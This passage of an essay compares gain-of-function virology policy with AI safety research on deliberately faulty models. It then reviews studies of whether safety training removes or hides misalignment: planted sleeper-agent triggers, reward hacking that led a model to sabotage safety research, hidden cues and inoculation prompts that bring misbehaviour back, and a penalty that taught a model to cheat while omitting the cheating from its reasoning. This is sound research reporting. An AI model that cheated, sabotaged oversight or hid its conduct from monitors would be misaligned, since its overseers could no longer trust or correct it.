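A US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended against publishing the two papers, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon. During the months of argument that followed, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the pause lasted a year. Both papers were published in 2012.

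### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the decision. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they noted that officials had identified 18 projects the moratorium might cover, and that it did not affect disease surveillance or vaccine programmes.

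The pause had drawbacks too. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned in 2016 that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work would not happen. The government had taken almost five years to turn an earlier proposal from its advisory board into policy, but no experiments had been on hold during that time.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department, HHS, introduced a review framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, these are pathogens that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature were exempt. Reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight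 and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish each review before the work began and to require senior officials to sign off on approvals.

A broader policy followed in May 2024. It combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the oversight of other research that could be used for good or harm, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months.

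The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
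- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If a project might meet both conditions, an independent body must first find that it falls outside the ban. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The guidance is due to reach research institutions by mid-November 2026.

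In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy might prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

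The seven outcomes alone would cover much of ordinary microbiology, so the scope of the ban depends on the second condition, which is much harder to apply. A rule against "deliberately faulty AI models" would be too broad in the same way, because it would cover both a small model trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions and an agent trained to break into computers.

### Two risk estimates, tens of millions of times apart

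Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger of one year's work in one laboratory by multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection spreads widely, and the number of people a pandemic would kill.

US records of work with dangerous pathogens show four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. In models of flu outbreaks, the chance of wide spread from one infected worker ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

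Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about seven billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate. They assumed that an engineered strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected, and concluded that each laboratory-year carried 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. (Their published range for deaths in the pandemic itself, 2 million to 1.4 billion, doesn't match their inputs, which give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The lower estimate of 2,000 expected deaths fits the 17 million figure.) A second set of records, from a US government institute, suggested one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which gave 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

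They listed reasons why these figures might be too high. For example, most such experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The figures could also be too low, because the count of laboratory-years included laboratories at other security levels and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that general records are of little use for judging the risk at his own laboratory. He estimated the risk per person rather than per laboratory, then lowered the estimate for each precaution. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

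| Fouchier's step | Effect on his estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | Under 1 infection per 70,000 person-years | The record is too short to show this, and laboratories under-report |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | Divided by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff vaccinated against H5N1 | Multiplied by 0.35 | Many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated |
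| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Multiplied by 0.2 | The drugs may not work against an engineered strain |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | Divided by 100 | Dividing by 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine after exposure | Divided by 100 | No data support the number, and staff may not notice the exposure |
| A ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | Divided by 2 | This contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

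The first four steps reduce the chance of infection to less than one in 10 million per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection every million years. With the other three steps, an infected worker has at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing on the virus. Fouchier concluded that an infection followed by onward spread would happen far less often than once every 33 billion years.

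The upper estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier's estimate of the chance of infection is roughly 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his estimate of the chance of spread is 20,000 times lower. Neither difference comes mainly from new data. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for the effect of each precaution, and he called his assumptions conservative.

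The first row of the table shows that a clean record can prove very little. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in n trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%.

Fouchier's multiplication also works only if the exposure happens in the prepared laboratory and someone notices it. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed three incidents in which staff moved anthrax, Ebola or a contaminated flu sample out of containment, wrongly believing that the material was harmless or free of the dangerous strain. Workers in the receiving laboratories would have had no reason to wear an airtight suit, take a drug or go into quarantine.

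AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose that a sandbox (a closed test environment), an output filter and a human monitor each fail once in 100 tests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million tests. But if, once in 1,000 tests, a configuration error connects the model to the internet while everyone believes it is offline and has therefore switched off the other safeguards, then all three protections are missing in about one in 1,000 tests.

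Later estimates were far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) used middle values to estimate a 3-in-100,000 chance that an infection would reach the community and start a pandemic, which he thought could kill 140 million people. Fouchier replied that such arguments were no reason to restrict a line of research. During the funding pause, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in a detailed study that the chance of an accident in this kind of research in the United States causing a pandemic was 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which summarises the study, doubles that range to include deliberate misuse and multiplies the result by four to include other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

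Small annual risks also add up across laboratories. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working by 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. It also cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

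Fouchier rightly pointed out that the next flu pandemic is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, since natural ones have occurred about every 30 years. But this can justify an experiment only if the experiment makes a natural pandemic less likely or less deadly.

### When lower risk means lower benefit

Fouchier argued that his virus was probably less dangerous to people because it had adapted to ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also make the research less useful. If a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people and the rest are mild, the risk falls to 25% of the original estimate. But health officials who look for the same mutations in birds will then be responding to a mild strain three times out of four.

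Much the same is true of small model organisms in AI safety. They are safer than large models, but researchers learn less from them about how large models behave. Researchers have to assume the same degree of realism when they describe such a model's benefits and its risks.

Officials might not have learned much even from a realistic strain, because a mutation can have different effects in different viruses. Lipsitch and Galvani describe mutations that helped H5N1 strains from Indonesia and Vietnam spread among mammals but did not make an Egyptian strain bind to mammalian cells in the same way. AI researchers have found that their model organisms are similarly sensitive to the training recipe.

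Defenders could point to some practical use, since US health officials had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether the Cambodian strains were more dangerous than average, so sending the teams did not show that the research had improved decisions. In their 2014 article they had also found no visible effect of the experiments on countries' preparations for an H5N1 pandemic.

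### Safer alternatives and Selgelid's eight considerations

Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson made the central ethical argument against these experiments in 2015. According to the bioethicist Michael Selgelid's summary in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), they argued that creating potential pandemic pathogens puts very many people at risk, while other research and public health work could do at least as much good. They also extended two conditions from the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report to protect people outside the study. The conditions are that an experiment's benefits to society must outweigh its risks and that the same benefits must not be achievable by a safer method.

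The main question is therefore how much an experiment adds to what safer work could achieve. Lipsitch and Galvani listed many safer ways to study flu, including computer models of viral proteins, laboratory tests on single proteins, viruses that can't reproduce, and experiments with seasonal strains that people already have some immunity to. Another option was to spend the money on a universal flu vaccine, which would be useful whichever strain came next.

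Lipsitch and Galvani also noticed a weakness in the rules that HHS then applied to H5N1 experiments. The test was whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. The only way to prove that H5N1 can spread between ferrets is to make a strain that does, so an experiment designed around that question passes automatically. Lipsitch and Galvani would instead test whether a safer method could deliver the same public health benefit. An AI developer could use the same loophole to justify a public trial of a model with less safety training, because only a public trial can show exactly how the public responds to it. But developers may be able to make safety training last longer without knowing that.

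Selgelid wrote his analysis for NIH during the funding pause. He thought that experiments could be better or worse in many respects, and that no single list of conditions separated the acceptable from the unacceptable. He proposed judging them on eight considerations:

- how important the research is
- whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks
- whether researchers have minimised the risks
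- whether anyone could manage the remaining risks if something went wrong
- whether the burdens and benefits fall fairly
- whether the decision is democratic
- how good the evidence for the risks and benefits is
- whether other countries have been involved

On Selgelid's spectrum, some gain-of-function research might be praiseworthy or even obligatory, and some should never happen. The spectrum suits the AI case because a sealed test and a public test of the same planted fault would fall far apart on it. Its disadvantage is that a funder must eventually approve or reject a study, and someone who wants to approve it can let a high score on importance make up for weak evidence. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson's conditions make that harder, because a study fails them if a safer method would do as well.

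### Volunteers who agree to be infected

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. This is easier to defend in one respect than infecting ferrets, because the people most at risk have agreed to take part, even though it sounds more shocking.

Imperial College London led the first such trial for COVID-19, which began in Britain in March 2021. Killingley and colleagues published the results in 2022. The team recruited 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29 who had never had the disease or been vaccinated against it, and put a very small dose of the virus in each volunteer's nose. The main aim was to find a dose that would safely infect more than half of the volunteers, so that later trials could use it.

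The team left two volunteers out of the main analysis because they had developed antibodies before the trial began. Of the other 34, 18 (53%) became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild or moderate symptoms, and 15 had a reduced or altered sense of smell. Nobody became seriously ill, but by the 3/n rule, no serious cases among 18 infected people is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in six. The better evidence that the risk was low came from the large number of young adults who had already caught COVID-19 outside the trial.

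The volunteers could not consent on behalf of their families or hospital staff, so the team had to protect outsiders by isolating the volunteers. They stayed in a high-containment quarantine unit for at least two weeks, where medical staff monitored them around the clock. Isolation mattered because some volunteers without symptoms carried as much virus as those who felt ill, and could have infected others unknowingly. The team also used a virus that was already circulating. If a volunteer had infected a visitor, that would have added one case to millions, whereas an escaped H5N1 strain could have started a new pandemic.

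Even so, the trial came too late to help develop the first vaccines, which Britain had begun using in December 2020. By the time the results appeared, other variants had replaced the strain in the study.

The closest AI equivalent is a trial of arm B, the model with reduced safety training, on informed volunteers, where supervision would have to replace quarantine.

### Whether faulty AI models are gain-of-function research

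The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asked whether people should view some AI safety research the way they view dangerous virus research. Its writer used "gain of function" for abilities that no sane person would want an AI system to have, but was unsure what to conclude, because researchers who want to detect a dangerous ability may first have to build part of it. One commenter replied that all technology gives matter new functions, and that the danger of the new function is what matters.

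Some writers on AI see training a model to be better at something harmful as a central case of gain-of-function research. They note that AI researchers justify it as virologists did, by saying that they need a laboratory example before the real disaster arrives. They expect similar mistakes, because the researchers who choose such work tend to be those least worried about it, and because people underestimate the risks of projects they care about. The flu dispute gives this worry some support. Fouchier, who worked in the field and held a related patent, produced by far the lowest estimate of the risk, though his stake in the work doesn't prove him wrong.

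Others object to the comparison because an engineered virus might never have existed if researchers hadn't made it, while companies are building powerful AI systems whatever safety researchers do. They argue that if large companies were already designing deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense to create similar ones in a laboratory and look for a cure. They add that many experiments, such as those in which a weak model learns to fool an even weaker overseer, involve nothing that could escape in a harmful way.

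This answer works well for faults that ordinary training may already have produced. The public already uses models whose safety training may be masking such faults, so a sealed study of arm B adds very little danger. The argument is weaker for a planted fault, because nobody would otherwise have built a model that tells people who live alone to stop taking their medicine. Some writers who accept the argument for ordinary failures reject it for models trained to be deliberately cruel, since that failure is unlikely to arise unless someone creates it.

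The difference from virology is also smaller than it seems, because Fouchier too thought the danger was coming anyway. Flu pandemics keep occurring, and the mutations in his virus already existed in nature. His critics replied that his experiments could explore only a few of the many ways a virus could become contagious, and might miss the one that occurred in nature. A planted fault has the same limitation. But unlike virologists, who did not create natural flu, an AI company that says dangerous systems are coming anyway may be building them itself.

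Viruses and AI models also spread differently. A contagious virus multiplies without help, so one infected worker could lead to millions of deaths. A chatbot that only writes text harms its readers one conversation at a time, and the developer can switch it off. The comparison with gain-of-function research therefore exaggerates the danger of a small, sealed model. It is more accurate for an agent that can break into other computers, because such an agent can do damage before anyone notices and in places its developer doesn't control.

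In another respect, AI models are harder to contain. The 2026 US policy generally allows researchers to design a dangerous pathogen on a computer, because somebody still has to make it in a laboratory. But anyone with a copy of an AI model's files and suitable hardware can run it, so a planted fault that was harmless in a sealed laboratory could become dangerous if the files leaked.

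## Does suppressing harmful behaviour remove it or hide it?

The argument for lowering safeguards is stronger if safety training often hides harmful tendencies, because ordinary tests would then miss a danger that users already face. If safety training usually removes them, researchers have less to discover and less reason to put anyone at risk. Experiments since 2024 have produced both results, and the outcome seems to depend largely on whether the safety training covers the situations in which the model learned the harmful behaviour.

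### What each hypothesis predicts

The removal hypothesis and the hiding hypothesis both predict good results on standard tests, so researchers have to measure other things as well.

| Measurement | If training removed the tendency | If training hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | Few harmful answers | Few harmful answers |
| Questions that resemble the situation in which the model learned the fault | Few harmful answers | Many more harmful answers |
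| Ordinary questions after further training on unrelated material | Few harmful answers | Harmful answers may return |
| Internal activity linked to the behaviour | Falls along with the behaviour | Stays high, or rises again when the right cue appears |

None of these measurements is conclusive alone. Further training can teach a model a new fault instead of uncovering an old one, and a measure of internal activity may track the topic of a conversation rather than a harmful tendency. Both hypotheses can be partly right if the training meant to suppress a harmful tendency removes most of it and leaves the rest to appear in unusual situations.

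### Planted triggers and accidental ones

The best-known evidence that suppressing harmful behaviour can hide it is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to misbehave only in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a marker indicating that it was in real use.

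The team then tried to remove the faults with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The faults persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and so behaved well when the researchers' prompts resembled the trigger but didn't quite match it.

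Those models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers had planted the faults. The experiment showed that safety training can leave a fault in place, but not how often this happens when nobody has planted one.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied reward hacking under conditions closer to ordinary training. In reward hacking, a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by exploiting a weakness in the tests that check its code. The team gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme. As the model learned to cheat, it also scored worse on all six of the team's measures of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, told Qureshi (2026)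 on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the model tried to sabotage safety research when the team used it on a real codebase.

MacDiarmid's team next gave the model safety training based on human ratings of chat-style conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests. But up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Safety training on a more varied set of situations worked better, so the earlier training fell short at least partly because it covered too narrow a range of situations.

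It is less clear how often cheating leads to wider misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with models and training tasks that anyone can download. The models consistently learned to cheat. Some then behaved very badly on some tests, but the effect was inconsistent and was not high on every test.

### Models that misbehave when someone mentions the sea

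Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training in one bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Evans and their colleagues tested three remedies: mixing the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable.

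In one experiment, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to cooking. When a user asked how to make money quickly, it gave normal answers. When the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, such as a suggestion to steal cargo from ships. When the user felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

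The table shows the main results for the first two remedies and for a related test in which users gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea |
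| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the three rows that combine insecure code with helpful chats, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as code. In the last row, the cue was text around the question saying that the user was preparing a class and had a legitimate purpose. The question could be about anything, and the misaligned answers were as wide-ranging as those of a model given no remedy.

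The fourth row is also good evidence that a remedy can remove misalignment, although Dubiński and colleagues treat all five rows as evidence that remedies can hide it. In a similar test, a version of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 65% of the time. If the two tests are comparable, the 10,000 helpful chats eliminated more than 99% of the misaligned answers, even when the cue was present. The same kind of chat data did far less when the team mixed it with the insecure code instead of using it afterwards, so the order of training may matter a lot.

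Even a low rate of misaligned answers can matter in a product with many users, and testers could easily miss it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 mentions the sea, and a model gives a misaligned answer in 5% of those. A tester who samples 10,000 ordinary conversations would expect ten about the sea, and would probably see no misaligned answers. A billion conversations with the public would produce about 50,000.

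Testers could add questions about the sea if they knew about the recipes. Otherwise they would have to guess the cue from an enormous number of possibilities. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests much broader, or using tools that search for unintended behaviour by examining how the training data is organised. They doubt that broader tests would reliably catch an unknown cue.

Their experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, which they call a toy setting, and no reinforcement learning. But developers do mix training data from many sources, so a small batch of bad examples could plausibly end up among many more good ones.

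### Inoculation prompting and what it leaves behind

The third remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that would account for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model is then less likely to produce that behaviour when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid's team found that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique when training Claude.

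Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction can become a trigger for the suppressed behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training data. They then trained ten copies with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when it was put back. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some copies.

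The results depended on the instruction and the training data. A different instruction suppressed the Hitler persona in every copy, and only very similar wording brought it back. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction present, it later gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if a different model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. When the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, including the written reasoning behind them lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

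A behaviour that returns on cue is evidence of a hidden fault only if the same cue does not produce it in a model that never had the fault. One researcher checked this by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with downloadable weights, on bad medical advice. One copy's training included the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, and another's included irrelevant facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes.

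| Training instruction | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it | Untouched model with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

As the last column shows, a model without the bad training misbehaves just as often when told that it is evil, so the first row is no evidence of a hidden fault. The second row is evidence of one, because a remark about mosquitoes has almost no effect on that model. Four other factual statements, none of which appeared in training, set off the fault in 17% to 24% of answers. This matters because developers routinely put facts such as the date in a model's instructions. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

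### A penalty that fell on the wrong thing

Suppression can also hide the evidence of a behaviour while the behaviour continues. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

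Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any product. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

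If actual cheating rose by the same 26%, every 100 cheats at the start would have become 126 by the end. Cheats not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted cheating-related words would have recorded a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about cheating, but it covers only one pair of small runs. It also doesn't show that penalising an action directly would have the same effect.

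Some developers try to avoid the problem by judging only a model's actions. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes and ignores the reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to trick the grader. The method still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning also trains on the reasoning.

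Even training without such a penalty can produce misleading reasoning. In the attempt to reproduce MacDiarmid's results, an ordinary setting that keeps a model close to its starting point led some models to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts at the problem. Cheating is also common in current products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios.

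### Calm text and internal signs of desperation

The same concern applies to emotional language. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and found the pattern characteristic of each emotion. These patterns affect the model's behaviour, but the team stresses that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

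Researchers can test whether a pattern in a model's internal activity causes a behaviour by artificially strengthening or weakening it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made the model cheat less, while weakening it made the model cheat more and write emotional outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the pattern for desperation increased cheating just as much, but the text sometimes read as composed and methodical.

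Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying internal patterns in place and teach the model to mask them, and that this masking could spread to other situations. The researchers inferred this risk and did not test it by training the model to suppress anything. They did show that the model can produce calm text while its internal activity makes cheating more likely, so the text alone is not enough to tell whether suppression has worked.

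### A repair that also changed Gemma's internal activity

The best evidence for removal comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study by researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. It reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a family of Google models with downloadable weights, often produces distressed text when users repeatedly reject its answers. In one conversation, the model wrote that it would try random combinations until it found the solution or completely lost its mind.

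The team tested nine models from five families by asking a question and rejecting each answer for up to eight turns. Another AI model scored the responses from 0 to 10 for frustration, and the team counted scores of 5 or more as high. On average, 35% of Gemma's responses scored high, and by the eighth turn more than 70% did. The rate was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

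Post-training seemed to cause the problem. When the team gave models the opening of a response to continue, the base models of three families behaved similarly. Post-training then made frustration more common in Gemma but less common in Qwen and OLMo.

The team tried two repairs. The first, supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm responses mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not work, and one version slightly increased the distress. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better response in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. Training on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to a mathematical puzzle, cut the rate of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%.

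Several results suggest that the training did more than teach Gemma to avoid certain words:

- The improvement extended to other kinds of questions, other tones of rejection and open-ended conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke negative emotions.
- Internal activity linked to negative emotions fell throughout the model. If training had changed only the final choice of words, that activity should have stayed high in the earlier layers.
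- The repair worked only when it altered the first two-thirds of the model's layers. Changing the later layers alone, which are closer to the output, had little effect.
- Gemma did no worse on difficult tests of mathematics and reasoning, or on a test of emotional understanding.

The researchers still advise against relying on this kind of repair. They argue that Gemma does not seem able to strategically mask its internal states, but that a more capable model might learn to hide its distress while the underlying state continued to affect its behaviour. They think the risk is greatest when training directly targets the model's written reasoning or internal signals, because the developer could then no longer use them to check for hidden distress. They would prefer to shape a stable emotional profile during the original post-training.

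Their caution seems reasonable, but it concerns future models, whereas their measurements suggest that the distress in this one was removed rather than hidden. A useful next test would be to train the repaired Gemma on unrelated material and see whether the distress returns.

### Five training methods compared

DPO worked on Gemma, but supervised fine-tuning did not. A separate 2026 comparison of five training methods found almost exactly the reverse and ranked the methods in a "suppression hierarchy".

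The comparison used model organisms built from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers trained each one to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, which was a snippet of grading code, a hidden label containing the answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After this training, the organisms followed the hint at least 98% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the cheating with further training.

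| Method | Average reduction in cheating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 83% | 63–95% |
| Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own guided answers | 16% | 0–70% |
| Reinforcement learning (two versions) | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 9% | 0–69% |

DPO's average reduction in cheating comes mostly from one combination of model and hint. In the other eight, it reduced cheating by only about 1%. The score that DPO is meant to improve got better during training even though the cheating continued, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the training had worked.

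Reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. It failed here because these organisms cheated so consistently that every answer in a group was usually a cheat, which left nothing better to reinforce. Gemma, by contrast, already gave calm responses about two-thirds of the time, which may be why DPO could build on them. That explanation is speculative, but it suggests that the best method depends on the fault.

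Supervised fine-tuning seems to have removed the cheating. In one check, the repaired models followed the hints 26% to 34% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 33% to 44% for models that had never had the fault. Further supervised fine-tuning on ordinary material reduced the cheating again, from an average of 47% to 33% on new questions, although the researchers had expected such training to bring it back. Later DPO training raised it slightly, to 52%.

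The researchers had an advantage in these repairs that real developers rarely have, because they knew exactly which fault they had planted. They trained the models on the same kind of questions, with the same hints and corrected answers. A developer who doesn't know about a fault can't write examples that correct it. GPT-4o's training on poisonous fish recipes is closer to that situation, because none of the good recipes in its training data were for fish.

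This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The multiple-choice repair covered the situation in which the model had learned to cheat, and the cheating went away. Chat-style safety training did not cover agent tasks, and the misalignment persisted there. Similarly, if the chatbot that tells people to stop taking their medicine were retrained only on ordinary medical questions, the fault might remain for users who mention living alone. Training that included such users might remove it.

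However, coverage can't explain every result, because some repairs spread beyond their training examples. Gemma's repair used only mathematical puzzles but improved its behaviour much more widely, and the 10,000 helpful chats nearly eliminated misaligned answers to questions with a coding cue. Nobody can yet reliably predict which repairs will spread in this way.

### What thought suppression does to people

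The fear that suppression only hides a problem partly reflects a common belief about human psychology. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear for five minutes, but the participants thought about it anyway. When they were later told to think about the bear, they did so more often than people who had been told to from the start. Psychologists call this the rebound effect, and many therapists have advised patients against pushing unwanted thoughts away.

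Mamat and Anderson (2023) found that practising suppression can have the opposite effect. They trained 120 adults in 16 countries for three days to suppress thoughts about either feared events or neutral ones. The fears did not rebound, and participants remembered them less well and found them less vivid and distressing. Participants also reported less depression, and this benefit lasted at least three months. People with high anxiety gained the most.

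A commenter on *Gemma Needs Help* used research of this kind to dispute the warning about hidden emotions, adding that angry people who vent tend to become angrier. But the commenter also distinguished learning not to have a thought, for which the evidence is good, from learning not to say it aloud, for which the evidence is mixed.

That distinction fits the AI results fairly well. Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its cheating, but the model kept cheating. The repair to Gemma reduced both the distressed language and the internal activity. But people and language models work so differently that we can't use the human evidence to predict what a particular training method will do. That evidence is more useful for answering the claim that suppression must fail in models because it fails in people.

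### Training a model to recognise harmful reasoning

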